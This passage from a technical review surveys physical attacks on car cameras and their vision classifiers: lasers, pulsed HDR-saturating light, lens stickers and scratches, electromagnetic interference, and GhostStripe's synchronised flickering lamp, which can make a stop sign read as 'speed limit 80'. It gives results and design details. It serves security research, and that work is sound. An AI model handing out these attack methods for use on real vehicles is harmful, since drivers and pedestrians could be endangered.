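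They shone a laser into the lens and recorded how it changed the picture. A strong beam washed out the whole frame, and a weaker one tinted it. A flickering beam left a coloured band, which could also upset the camera's colour correction elsewhere in the frame. If the band moved quickly, the camera kept refocusing and blurred the background. The team chose a narrow, steady band, because a wide one greatly lowered the detector's confidence that a traffic light was present. They tried many widths and positions on a picture of a light and found some that barely disturbed detection. The wrong colour appeared over a wide range of beam strengths, but that range differed from case to case, so the team used measurements to model the laser's effect and searched the model for good settings.

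The researchers tested the attack on two open-source recognition systems with five cameras, including a model used on Tesla cars. In the combinations where the attack worked best, the systems classified a green light as red 86.25% of the time and a red light as green 30% of the time. Mistaking red for green is more dangerous because it can send a car into crossing traffic, while mistaking green for red makes it stop unnecessarily. The researchers also fooled the systems in a moving vehicle, over consecutive frames, from more than 40 metres away.

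A traffic light is an easier target than a sign in one respect, because its message is its colour and the recognition software in Baidu's Apollo sorts lights into only four states (red, green, yellow and unlit). A red band therefore pushes every green light towards the same wrong answer. Signs also differ in shape and symbol, and a classifier may have 43 classes for them, so a red band does not push it towards any particular wrong sign.

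Later researchers who wanted a steady, chosen error have mostly targeted the traffic light or sign instead of the lens. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (*Fool the Stoplight*, 2025) point out that the attack in *Rolling Colors* has to synchronise with the victim's camera and track the car. They put printed patches under the traffic light instead. A group that included Chen and Rampazzi aimed a laser at the traffic light, where the reflectors inside the housing scatter the beam. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, that attack worked from up to 25 metres and reached 100% success in some indoor tests with a slow vehicle. Guo and colleagues targeted the sign because they wanted a wrong reading that stays the same from frame to frame.

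### Pulsed light and merged exposures

In September 2026, Domeke and colleagues returned to shining light at the camera, but targeted a different weakness. Their attack, FLASH (Fusion-Level Attack by Saturating HDR), works on cameras that use temporal HDR. It does not require a band in a particular place or a particular wrong answer.

The exposures that such a camera merges can differ greatly in length. One commercial sensor design takes exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The short one keeps detail in bright areas, and the long one collects enough light from the shadows. In the standard method, software divides each reading by its exposure time, which gives an estimate of the scene's brightness at that pixel, and then averages the estimates:

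*Ê* = Σ *wⱼ*·(*Iⱼ* / Δ*tⱼ*) / Σ *wⱼ*

*Iⱼ* is the pixel's reading in exposure *j*, Δ*tⱼ* is the exposure's length, and *wⱼ* is the reading's weight in the average, which is usually low for readings close to black or to the sensor's maximum. If the light stays constant, the estimates agree apart from noise.

Pulsed light makes the exposures' brightness estimates disagree. In an invented example, the scene's brightness is 1, and a lamp adds light 100 times as strong for 2 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond long exposure. That exposure collects 50 units from the scene and 200 from the lamp, so its estimate is 250/50, or 5. The other two exposures miss the pulse, and their estimates stay at 1. With equal weights, the merged estimate is (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.3.

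The merged brightness estimate is now too high, yet the final picture can come out darker. The next step, tone mapping, compresses the estimated brightness into the range that a screen or a model can use, and it may darken the whole picture if the scene seems more than twice as bright as it is. The pulse can also saturate the long exposure completely. A careful merging method then ignores that exposure and uses only the two short ones, which collect at most an eighth as much light. At night that may be too little to show anything in the shadows. Some cameras skip the brightness estimate and choose, pixel by pixel, whichever exposures have the best contrast and are neither too dark nor too bright. The pulse disrupts this choice, and the picture loses contrast. Manufacturers keep their merging software secret, so Domeke's group could not tell which of these failures occurred in a given camera.

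The explanation also shows why the attacker needs to know little about the system. The damage happens before any detector or classifier receives the picture, so the attacker doesn't have to study the model. The light goes into the lens and the merging affects the frame, so the attacker doesn't have to line anything up with a sign. Exact timing doesn't matter either, because the pulses only have to fall unevenly across the exposures. A long exposure catches several rapid pulses whenever it starts, while a very short one usually misses them. If the short exposure does catch a pulse, the pulse floods it and its estimate is wrong in the other direction, but the exposures still disagree. The team did choose a pulse rate that suits common frame rates, so that the effect roughly repeats from frame to frame.

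The attacker still needs a clear line of sight, a strong enough lamp and a rough aim. Cameras that measure bright and dark areas at the same moment, with two kinds of light-sensitive element in each pixel, should not have this weakness, but the team did not test any.

### What FLASH did to eight cameras

Domeke's group tested seven cameras indoors and an eighth on a car. Indoors, the lamp and a test board each stood 2 metres from the camera in a nearly dark room. The team filmed the board four times with each camera: with the lamp off, with a steady light as bright at the camera as FLASH, with flashes at a randomly varying rate, and with FLASH. Any strong light in the lens changes the picture, so the team used these comparisons to isolate the effect of the timing.

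They counted a frame as severely darkened if it was at least 50% darker than the comparison recording, and as extremely darkened if it was at least 80% darker.

| Camera | Median change in brightness, against steady light | Extremely darkened frames, against steady light | Extremely darkened frames, against irregular flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
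| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The iPhone's picture alternated between dark and bright. Half its frames were almost black compared with the steady-light recording, and most of the others were much brighter. No frame was between 50% and 80% darker than in that recording. In all 10 FLASH trials, the Wyze camera, a home security model, also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when a scene is too dark to see. It never did so in 10 trials with steady light or 10 with irregular flashes.

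The darkening percentages are easy to misread because they are relative to a scene already lit by a bright lamp. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with the lamp off, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under irregular flashes and 9.0 under FLASH. FLASH therefore made the picture about 87% darker than steady light did, but only about 20% darker than the undisturbed room. In separate recordings compared with an undisturbed scene, the iPhone's median brightness rose by about 61 units on the same scale. The controls show that pulsed light can leave a picture dark when the same amount of steady light would brighten it.

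Strong light pulses can evidently disturb a camera even without HDR. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera was running in its ordinary single-exposure mode, yet 27.0% of its frames were severely darkened compared with steady light and 30.3% compared with irregular flashes. The team's evidence that HDR plays a role is the extremely darkened frames, which were far more common on the iPhone and the Wyze camera. However, three of the six cameras with HDR or similar processing never had such a frame.

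Distance and ambient light limited the effect. The iPhone's change in brightness fell from about 61 units at 2 metres to 13 at 8 metres, and it also fell when the lamp pointed off to one side. A little light in the room reduced the effect even more. The iPhone's median brightness changed by 60 units in the dark, 6 at 27 lux and less than 5 at 239 lux. All of these rooms were darker than sunset, which Köhler's group puts at about 400 lux. A computer simulation showed the same pattern. At 4 metres and at night, the weakest lamp darkened the picture by 15% and the strongest by 80%. By day the same lamps changed it by less than 4%, and the night-time effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

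### The parked car and its speed-limit sign

The eighth camera belonged to a comma 3X, a camera and computer unit that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Domeke's group mounted the unit in a car parked outdoors. The lamp stood 3 metres straight ahead of the camera, at the same height. The team filmed a speed-limit sign, an orange traffic cone, a pedestrian and the general road scene. For the control recordings, they left everything in place and switched the lamp off.

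The sign and the cone appeared in the same video, 100 frames long, so the same light reached the camera for both.

| Area of the picture | Median change in brightness | Largest darkening, or smallest brightening | Severely darkened frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | +234.2% | −61.8% | 23.0% |
| Speed-limit sign | +101.9% | +21.4% | 0% |
| Pedestrian (separate video) | +305.3% | +204.4% | 0% |

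The area around the cone went dark in 23.0% of the frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. The speed-limit sign never went dark. It was brighter than in the control recording in every frame, and its contrast with the background was at least 44% higher. The team reports that glare and lens flare made the area around the sign harder to see. They measured brightness and contrast but did not run a sign classifier on the video, so the test doesn't show whether a car would have misread or missed the sign, though the contrast figures give little reason to expect that it would.

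The same signal affected the cone and the sign differently in the same video, sometimes blotting out one and always brightening the other. In some recordings, a dark horizontal band crossed the road, which may mean that an object's height in the frame matters, as it does with a laser. The team did not trace the cause of the band.

The openpilot display also changed. With nothing in front of the car, it showed a green path. With the objects in place and the lamp off, it showed a red path, meaning the way was blocked. Under FLASH it showed neither. Domeke's group did not look inside the program, so they don't attribute this to any particular part of it. A missing line on a screen in a parked car is also not evidence of a driving error. The lamp was in a very favourable position for the attack, 3 metres in front of the windscreen, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about a fifth of a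 second.

### Stickers and scratches on the lens

An attacker who can reach the car does not need a lamp or have to time the attack. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter designed a single translucent sticker for the lens that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer for all objects of a certain type. Anything on the lens is too close to be in focus, so even a sharp dot becomes a soft blur in the picture, and the team could not choose pixels freely. They alternated between adjusting the pattern to fool the classifier and adjusting their description of the patterns that a real sticker can produce.

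In one way this is the strongest result on the lens, because the sticker needs no timing, keeps its pattern in the same place in every frame, and produces the error the attacker wants. A sticker made for stop signs would work on every stop sign the car passed. The attack still depends on the target, though, because the attacker has to choose the type of sign and the wrong answer beforehand, and has to know the classifier. He and colleagues mention a later sticker of the same kind against object detectors. They also point out a practical weakness, which is that the sticker adds the same visible pattern to every frame and can be found by inspecting the lens.

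The scratches designed by He's group look like ordinary wear and have no effect until a bright light shines through them. The group described each scratch by its angle and its distance from the centre of the lens cover, then searched for the pair of scratches that most distorted a vehicle's estimated distance over a whole sequence of frames. On recorded night scenes, random scratches changed one model's estimate by only 3%, while the best scratches changed it by 32%. Software that detects whole vehicles in three dimensions was less sensitive, with shifts of at most about 8.5%.

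The same team also tested whether a scratch still works on vehicles that were not used to design it. They grouped the vehicles by distance and direction, designed scratches on some scenes and tested them on others. The scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the model, the time of day and the direction of the error. A scratch can therefore carry over to new vehicles if they appear in roughly the same part of the picture.

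The scratches worked on real cameras too. The team engraved them into acrylic and glass covers and filmed an approaching car with two cameras mounted one above the other, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean one. The effect was largest when the car was about 20 metres away, and in the strongest case the software estimated its distance as about 26 metres. The scratched cover made almost no difference at night when the car's headlights were off.

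That last control also shows why the result is hard to carry over to signs. The headlights that make the scratch produce a streak are on the object whose distance is misjudged. A sign has no lamp, so another bright point in the right place would have to produce the streak. He's group did not test any signs, but they describe an earlier attack on signs that used lens flare. The attackers picked a flare from a set of ready-made images and calculated where it had to fall in the picture to land on the target sign, so the attack depended on a particular sign in a particular place.

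### Interference without light

Sound can also disturb a camera by shaking the movable parts of its lens or stabiliser, which blurs the picture. In 2022, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used electromagnetic signals to disturb CCD sensors, the type on which the laser had produced no bands. Kühr and colleagues class both methods as invasive environmental influences. Electromagnetic interference is more similar to the light attacks because it also produces coloured strips on other cameras.

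Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, attribute the strips to missing rows of the picture. The camera sends each row to the computer in its own packet, and interference makes some packets disappear. The sensor's rows alternate between red and green filters and green and blue filters, so when a row goes missing, the software matches the following rows to the wrong colours. It takes green readings for red or blue, and red or blue readings for green.

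With the invented paint from the earlier example, a stop sign's red field has readings of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05 in red, green and blue. Inside a strip, the red and blue channels receive the green reading, 0.05. The green channel receives blue readings in one row and red ones in the next, which average 0.275, so the field turns dark green. The white letters, at 0.80 in every channel, stay white, and a black and white speed-limit sign would hardly change. A real sensor would also tint white surfaces somewhat, because its raw readings for the three colours are not equal before the software balances them. The sign doesn't affect which rows go missing, but its paint determines how much a strip changes its appearance.

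Liao's group simulated the strips because real interference requires expensive equipment. To check the simulation, they took 100 pictures that another team had rephotographed under real interference at three strengths, and added simulated strips to the originals in the same number and positions. Twelve detectors lost about the same amount of accuracy on the real and simulated versions. The differences were not statistically significant, though tests with only twelve detectors could have missed a moderate difference.

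The team then applied the strips to 10,000 images from a driving dataset and ran three models built for driving. The score they used, mean average precision, combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. Averaged over the three models, it fell as follows:

| Scene | 1–6 strips | 7–12 strips | 13–20 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −21.7% | −52.7% | −70.9% |
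| City street | −10.3% | −35.8% | −59.3% |

The losses were about the same size in clear weather and rain, and by day and night. The models were also worse at marking the part of the road where a car can drive, though this score fell by only about 11% to 14% at the highest strength. In some pictures, a model marked the oncoming lane as free to use. All three models were trained to detect only vehicles, so the study has no results for signs.

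### Losing a sign and misreading one

Some of these attacks remove information, so the car misses an object or gets a poor image of it, while others make the car's system produce a particular false result.

| Attack | Does the mechanism need to know the target? | Does one signal work on many targets? | Is the error the same for all? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser bands (Köhler and colleagues) | No | Yes, in simulation | Mostly: objects disappear | Loss |
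| Band over a traffic light (Yan and colleagues) | Yes, its colour and position | Partly, with adjustment for each case | Yes, among lights of one colour | Chosen |
| FLASH (Domeke and colleagues) | No | The signal stays the same, but its effect varies | Only if the whole frame goes dark | Loss |
| Lens sticker | For the design, yes | Yes, within one type of object | Yes, within that type | Chosen |
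| Scratches (He and colleagues) | For the design, yes | Partly, for vehicles in a similar position | The direction is, the size is not | Chosen, in distance |
| Electromagnetic strips (Liao and colleagues) | No | Yes, for vehicles, in simulation | Not measured | Loss |

In these studies, only attacks designed for a particular kind of target produced a chosen error. The attacks that needed no knowledge of their target only removed information. This fits the argument from image formation that an attacker who ignores the sign gives up control. The sample is small and the teams had different aims, so the results don't prove that an attack can't produce a chosen error without knowledge of its target. Projecting a picture of a sign into the lens would be such an attack.

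Many cars remember a traffic sign once they have registered it, so an attack that hides one has to work for the whole approach. Half of the iPhone's frames under FLASH were not dark. If a laser hid a sign in 90% of frames, the highest rate in Köhler's simulation, the detector would still find it in about five of the 48 frames of an approach at 50 km/h. Whether five are enough depends on how many frames the car's software requires before it accepts a sign, which none of these experiments measured.

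## Experiments with flickering light shone on the sign

An attacker who lights the sign instead of the camera has to pick a sign first. Two teams have run the main experiments of this kind, one on everyday objects and one on road signs. Both computed their light signal from pictures of the object it would fall on. This often let them choose which wrong answer the system gave, which an attacker with a randomly timed laser cannot do. The road-sign team tested several signs separately, and the results varied widely between signs.

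### A coffee mug under a flickering lamp

Sayles and colleagues lit objects with LED lamps, photographed them with a phone and passed the pictures to a network that sorts images into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their main example was a coffee mug, which the network recognised in every test picture taken without the flicker. With the lamp flickering and an exposure of half a millisecond, the network classified the mug as perfume in 84% of 167 pictures taken from varied camera positions. With an exposure of 1.3 milliseconds, it did so in 72% of 194 pictures. It classified another object as "whistle", the intended answer, 79% of the time.

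To design the signal, the team took two photographs of each object, one in the room's ordinary light and one with the lamp at full power as well. Subtracting the darker picture from the brighter one leaves what the lamp alone contributes, so the object's paint enters the calculation here. A computer then searched for the lamp signal that minimises

average over *C*, *T* and δ of *J*( *C*( *T*(*A*) + *T*(*L*)·*g*(row + δ) ), *y\** )

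*A* is the picture in ordinary light, *L* is the picture lit only by the lamp, and *g* is the band pattern that the signal produces. *T* mirrors, rotates and resizes both pictures to imitate other camera positions, *C* imitates errors in colour, and δ shifts the bands up or down. *J* measures how far the classifier's output is from the chosen wrong class *y\**. Because the search averages over every shift, the attacker does not need to know when the camera starts a frame.

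The attacker needs to know the classifier's internals, the camera's exposure time, the delay between its rows and roughly how bright the room is. When the team searched for one signal that would work in widely varying room light, the search did not converge. They instead prepared several signals, each for a narrow range of brightness, and switched between them.

The wrong class also had to suit the object. The team first ran a short search for any misclassification, then took the ten classes that gained the most confidence and differed clearly in meaning from the true one (for the mug, they ignored "cup"). Results varied even among the best of these. In simulation, a street sign was classified as a monitor or a park bench in 99% of views and as a lipstick in 84%, while a rifle was classified as binoculars in only 35%.

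Sayles's group had dim rooms in mind, such as a home where an attacker has taken over a smart bulb to fool a doorbell camera. They scored separate pictures, each of which could show the bands at a different height. A car's camera films a sign many times as the car approaches, and the sign is small in the frame. In the group's simulations, the attack stayed reliable until the object filled only about a tenth of the picture. At 20 m, a road sign fills about a hundredth of the frame of the camera that Guo's group attacked. The detector solves the size problem by cropping the picture to the sign, but the crop moves from frame to frame.

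### Holding the bands still

Guo's group built a system called GhostStripe to keep the same bands on the same part of a sign from one frame to the next. They had to account for rolling bands, an approaching car, and a lamp that starts at an arbitrary moment in the camera's cycle.

The bands roll when the lamp's pattern repeats at a slightly different interval from the camera's frames. Suppose the camera takes a frame every 33.3 milliseconds and the lamp repeats its pattern every 33.0. In each new frame, the pattern begins 0.3 milliseconds earlier relative to the start of the frame. At 30 microseconds a row, the bands move up by 10 rows per frame. A sign 20 m away covers about 150 rows, so a band crosses it in 15 frames, or half a second, and the classifier receives a different picture in each frame. The flicker method that Guo's group ran for comparison, which used the signal from the Sayles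 design, had this flaw, so the classifier's wrong answers kept changing.

The bands stop rolling if the lamp pauses after each pattern so that the pattern and the pause together last exactly one frame. The attacker can look up the frame rate in the camera's data sheet. But the lamp may have started at any point in the camera's cycle, so the attacker can't predict the height at which the bands stand still or, despite knowing the order of the colours, which colour falls on the top of the sign.

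As the car approaches, the sign also moves up the picture and grows. From the roadside, GhostStripe measures how far away the car is, calculates where the sign must be in the frame, and shifts and stretches the pattern to fit. Computing a new pattern for every frame would take too long, so the team computed one in advance, for the smallest size at which the detector can find the sign, and enlarged it as the car came closer.

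These measures are enough for an untargeted attack. The classifier may give the same wrong answer for most of the approach, but the answer depends on where the bands happen to land. A targeted attack also requires timing the lamp to the start of each frame, which nobody can see from the roadside. The current a camera draws varies in step with its frames, so the team fitted a sensor to the camera's power wire, inside the car, and sent its signal to the lamp. An attacker would need access to the car beforehand, for example through a dishonest garage. Guo and colleagues leave to future research whether someone could sense the frame starts from a distance.

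With this sensor, the lamp could place a band within 6 rows of its intended position, even when the team had calibrated the timing on a different camera of the same model. The search for the targeted pattern allowed for shifts of up to a tenth of the sign's height, or about 9 rows at 32 m and 30 rows at 10 m. The roadside estimate of the sign's position in the image was less exact, with an error that Guo and colleagues put at under 20 rows. An error near 20 rows would exceed the allowance when the sign is far away.

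### The drive towards a stop sign

For the main trial, the team mounted the camera behind a car's windscreen and drove along a real road towards a lit stop sign at about 10 km/h. At that speed the car takes about 8 seconds to get from 32 m to 10 m from the sign, so the camera captures roughly 240 frames. The trial took place between 9 am and 5 pm under a partly cloudy sky, with the exposure set to 1 millisecond. The targeted version of the attack aimed to have the sign classified as "priority road".

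| Version of the attack | Attacker's knowledge | Frames with any wrong class, mean | Frames with any wrong class, median | Frames with the most common or chosen wrong class, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | White-box | 81.5% | 96.8% | about 50% |
| Untargeted | Black-box | 73.4% | 88.7% | about 50% |
| Targeted | White-box | at least 89.5% in every run | – | 83.2% |
| Targeted | Black-box | at least 89.5% in every run | – | 82.4% |

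The team's abstract gives a higher figure, "up to 94%" of frames, and the paper reports 97% for the targeted version. Both figures come from the best single runs and measure the share of frames assigned the same wrong class. The average comparable to the 94% is therefore about 50%, not 81.5%, and the average comparable to the 97% is about 83%.

Much of the untargeted attack's shortfall on the road comes from where the bands happen to land. They land at a random height and stay there for the whole run, and the pattern doesn't fool the classifier at every height. When the team computed the pattern, it already failed at about 13% of heights with full knowledge of the classifier (the white-box case) and at about 19% when they could only query it. On the road, the attack failed in an average of 18.5% and 26.6% of frames, respectively, so the failures already present in the design account for most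 of the shortfall. Results also varied widely between runs. Half of the white-box runs had at least 96.8% of frames wrong, so the other half must have averaged only about 65% to bring the mean down to 81.5%.

A run can also have many wrong frames without consistently producing the same wrong class. Neighbouring heights may produce different classes, so a misalignment of a few rows can change one wrong class to another. Of the untargeted runs, 35% were as consistent as the worst targeted run, though the attacker did not choose the resulting class.

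In the targeted version the height is no longer random, and the remaining failures come mostly from distance and the weather. When the car first had the whole sign in view, the classifier was wrong in 77.6% of frames and gave the attacker's chosen answer in 46.7%. Within 25 m, these rates stayed above 97% and 80%. At longer distances, less of the lamp's light reaches the camera, and fewer bands fit on the sign because it appears smaller. The team also suspects that changing conditions between runs explain why the white-box results varied more than the black-box ones.

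Early frames may matter more than Guo's group allows if the car remembers a sign once it has registered it. A few correct readings of "stop" at 30 m could then outweigh many wrong ones at 15 m. Even at the average success rate of the untargeted white-box attack, the classifier would read the sign correctly in about 44 of the 240 frames. The group argues that readings close to the sign count for more, because newer ones may overwrite older ones.

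Speed made no clear difference between 10 and 30 km/h. The team did not test higher speeds, but they expect that at very high speeds the delay between measuring the car's position and adjusting the lamp would become a problem. They recorded only the classifier's output, not any effect on a car's braking. They couldn't simulate the consequences either, because at the time they knew of no publicly available driving software that acts on the signs it reads. According to the project's web page, *GhostStripe*, they demonstrated the system live at a conference in Hangzhou in November 2024 and won the prize for the best demonstration.

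### The same method on other signs

The team then placed a stationary camera 16 m from the signs and repeated the untargeted attack on four of them. Later, on the indoor model road, they tried a second classifier with a different architecture and added a yellow and a blue sign. The table gives the share of frames that each classifier got wrong. Because the test conditions differ, comparing signs within a column is safer than comparing the classifiers.

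| Sign | First classifier, white-box | First classifier, black-box | Second classifier, white-box | Second classifier, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.8% | 81.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Yield | 54.8% | 0% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 92.3% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| Speed limit 80 km/h | 75.0% | 70.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Priority road | – | – | 82.7% | 70.5% |
| Ahead only | – | – | 91.5% | 82.4% |

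The yield sign stands out because neither classifier misread a single frame of it when the signal was designed using only queries. The lamp still puts bands on the sign, as it does on any other surface.

Guo's group attributes this to the sign's shape, an inverted triangle unlike any other sign tested. Light on the sign's face can't change its outline, and horizontal bands can't draw a new one. The first classifier's scores on clean signs support this explanation. Its second-ranked label for the stop sign was "speed limit 80", with a confidence of 0.7%. For the yield sign it was "priority road", with a confidence of about 5 in 100 quadrillion. Classifiers normally turn raw scores into confidences on an exponential scale, so the bands would have to overcome a raw-score lead of about 5 points for "stop" and about 38 for "yield".

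The gap in score doesn't fully explain which attacks succeed, though. "Priority road" ranked 27th among the classifier's answers for a clean stop sign, about 22 points behind, yet the targeted attack produced it in 99.3% of frames. The team also got the classifier to read the yield sign as "priority road" in 97.3% of frames when they knew the classifier's internals and synchronised the lamp with the camera. When they could only query the classifier, the rate fell to 10.1%. The yield sign best resists attackers who can't fix the height of the bands or can't see inside the model.

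The targeted results also show how much the choice of wrong class depends on the sign. Guo's group listed the classes they could produce in more than 60% of frames when they had full knowledge of the first classifier. They included only classes whose meaning conflicts with the real sign.

| Real sign | Conflicting classes above 60%, white-box | Of these, also above 60% black-box | Examples that worked both ways |
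|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 5 | Priority road, speed limit 80 |
| Yield | 1 | 0 | None |
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 10 | 8 | Speed limit 80, keep right |
| Speed limit 80 km/h | 14 | 8 | Speed limit 30, children crossing |

Some of the most dangerous errors are among the easiest to cause. Both a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 were misclassified as a speed limit of 80 in at least 99% of frames, whether the team knew the classifier's internals or only queried it.

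The attack failed on other targets because the lamp can only cast bands of color and can't draw a digit or an arrow. The search has to find a stack of tints that happens to raise the score of the chosen class. An attacker who can only query the model is even more limited, because the search then uses a few bands of equal height instead of setting the light row by row. With full knowledge of the model, the team turned a speed limit of 80 into "stop" in 99.6% of frames. With queries alone, the rate was 10.9%, and for "no vehicles" it fell from 74.6% to zero.

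No class appears on all four lists. "Priority road" is listed for the stop and yield signs but for neither speed limit, and "speed limit 80" is listed for the stop sign and the lower speed limit but not for the yield sign. With the second classifier and full knowledge, "speed limit 30" could be reached from the stop sign, the yield sign and the higher speed limit, but it isn't listed for the yellow or the blue sign. With queries alone, it did not exceed 36.9% for any of them.

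These results limit the claim that the attack is independent of the sign. The bands appear on every sign, but the classifier misreads some signs nearly always and others never, and its possible wrong answers vary by sign too. The results also don't show that one signal works on many signs. The 92.3% rate for the 30 km/h sign shows that the method can find a signal for that sign, not that the signal for the stop sign would have worked there.

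### Exposure, daylight and the sign's surface

Both teams found that the attack needs a short exposure. In a separate test of exposure times, Sayles's group reached about 94% on the mug at 1.3 milliseconds or less, and the attack stopped working above 4 milliseconds. In the indoor tests by Guo's group, the targeted attack also failed at 4 milliseconds, although the classifier still often misread a nearby sign as something other than the target.

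The attacker does not need to know the exposure exactly. The team designed signals for four exposures between 0.5 and 1.3 milliseconds and tested each at many other exposures. All four worked over a wide range, as long as the true exposure stayed below 2 milliseconds. Outside that range, the bands blur, or the picture becomes much brighter or darker than the pictures used to design the signal.

Guo's group does not regard the limit as an obstacle, because a camera on a moving car usually needs an exposure below 2 milliseconds to avoid motion blur. They cite a photography website for this, not measurements from cars. The claim is plausible by day, but at night a camera needs far more light, and HDR cameras can add exposures well above that limit. The longer exposures would smear out bands that are sharp in the shortest one, and the merged picture would depend on how the software weights the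 exposures. Guo's group reports no test on merged exposures.

Bright daylight lets the camera use a short exposure, which makes the bands sharp, but it also drowns out the lamp. On the indoor road, the team used studio lamps to imitate darker, overcast and fully lit conditions, and the share of frames with the chosen class fell as the light got brighter. They say an attacker would have to avoid places where direct sunlight falls on the sign, or use a much stronger lamp. The attack therefore needs light that is dim enough for the lamp to show but bright enough for the camera to keep its exposure short. The road trial under partly cloudy skies shows that such conditions occur in the daytime, but neither team measured how much of an ordinary day they cover.

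Guo's group also compared a matte stop sign with one covered in highly reflective sheeting, using a stationary camera at various distances. In darker surroundings, the attack worked about equally well on both. In brighter surroundings, it weakened faster with distance on the reflective sign. This may be partly because the sheeting reflects light directionally and the lamp stood near the sign's bottom edge. The sheeting also reflects more daylight, which overwhelms the lamp's light.

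The team describes the reflective sign as an addition to its set, so the stop sign in the main road trial was probably matte. Because signs on public roads commonly have reflective sheeting, the headline averages may be too high for them on a bright day.

### A classifier the attacker has never seen

In these experiments, "black-box" still means that the attacker can query a working copy of the victim's classifier. Without one, the attacker has to rely on a transfer attack.

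Guo's group optimised the lamp against one classifier, then gave the images of the sign recorded in the road trial to a second classifier. Both versions of the attack became less effective, the targeted one much more so, but the untargeted one still worked fairly well. According to the team, a targeted signal is tuned to one wrong class and a narrow range of heights, and another model doesn't share those details. An untargeted signal has to cause errors at any height, but any wrong class will do, so it has more ways to succeed.

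The test is fairly easy for the attack, because both classifiers sort signs into the classes of the same German benchmark and the team had designed the attack for the camera it used. A manufacturer's model may use other classes and other training data. The targeted attack also worked on a second camera indoors, but with settings fitted to that camera. The team says an effective attack is hard to launch without knowing the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate.

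The lamp can also target only one car at a time, because it adjusts its pattern to that car's distance. Guo and colleagues note that if two cars of the same model approach in neighbouring lanes, the attack can compromise only one of them. The second car's camera would still record bands, but at heights and sizes the attacker did not plan.

### Why the detector still finds the sign

The lamp on the sign hardly affected detection, whereas laser bands made detectors miss small objects. Guo's group compared the rectangles that the detector drew around the stop sign with and without the attack. Their overlap, as a share of the total area the two covered, stayed at about 0.94 at all distances. The group then cut the same rectangles out of pictures taken with the lamp switched off, and the classifier read every one correctly, so the wrong readings came from the bands and not from badly placed crops.

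This is probably because reflected light leaves the sign's outline and the contrast within each row intact, and the detector only has to recognise that a sign is there. That helps an attacker, because the car locates the sign correctly but misreads its meaning.

The team also tried to make a detector miss the stop sign. They tested this only in simulation, by pasting altered signs into video of an approach, and assumed a synchronised lamp and full knowledge of a newer detector. The attack hid the sign in some frames, but it worked less well than the attack on the classifier and needed shorter exposures and distances. A detector searches the whole frame, and the sign is only a small part of it, so the team concludes that fooling a detector takes sharper bands.

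### What the driver sees

The attack is meant to go unnoticed by people in the car, which depends on how the eye handles fast flicker. Each flash of light changes the electrical response of the receptors in the retina. Above a rate called the flicker fusion threshold, these responses merge into a constant level, which the brain interprets as continuous light. *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of measuring this threshold, gives a typical value of 35 to 40 flashes a second for normal adults, but also cites ranges of 10 to 60 and 50 to 90 from different studies. In *The speed of sight* (2024), Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues found that the thresholds of healthy participants differed by up to about 30 flashes a second.

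A lamp that fired only while the camera was exposing the sign would flash 30 times a second, slowly enough for many people to notice. Guo's group proposes repeating the pattern for the rest of each frame. One pattern lasts as long as the sensor takes to pass over the sign, plus the exposure time. With their camera and a 1-millisecond exposure, it lasts about 3.8 milliseconds at 32 m and 10 milliseconds at 10 m, so it repeats roughly 260 and 100 times a second, respectively. The lower rate is just above the highest reported thresholds for noticing flicker. Some of the 30-a-second flicker may also remain if a whole number of repeats doesn't fit into a frame.

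Those thresholds are for seeing the flicker itself, and moving eyes can reveal much faster changes. When the eye jumps, each flash lands on a new part of the retina, which may leave a row of separate images known as a phantom array. Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* that light flickering above 90 times a second can produce this effect even though nobody sees it flicker, and that the effect is more visible at night. Many car lights flicker at 200 times a second, and some people find the resulting pattern annoying. In *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026) had observers move their eyes across lights flashing between 50 and 3,500 times a second. The observers reported far fewer dashes, and a much shorter row, than the light had drawn on the retina.

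Sharp edges also help people notice fast flicker. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015) found in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* that people saw flicker artefacts at more than 500 changes a second when a display contained fine, sharp-edged detail. A stop sign has hard-edged white letters on a red field, but lighting the whole sign evenly with a lamp is not the same as changing the edges on a display.

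A driver glancing past the sign at dusk is thus more likely to notice something odd than a driver looking straight at it in daylight. In daylight, the lamp adds little to the light already on the sign, so the flicker is weak for both the eye and the camera. In the dark, the lamp supplies most of the light, which makes the bands in the picture stronger and a phantom array easier to see.

Neither team tested this on people. Guo and colleagues suggest a study in which volunteers would rate how suspicious a traffic sign looks when it is unaltered, lit by an ordinary lamp, lit by the attacker's lamp, or marked with stickers or paint.

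## Experiments with infrared patterns on the sign

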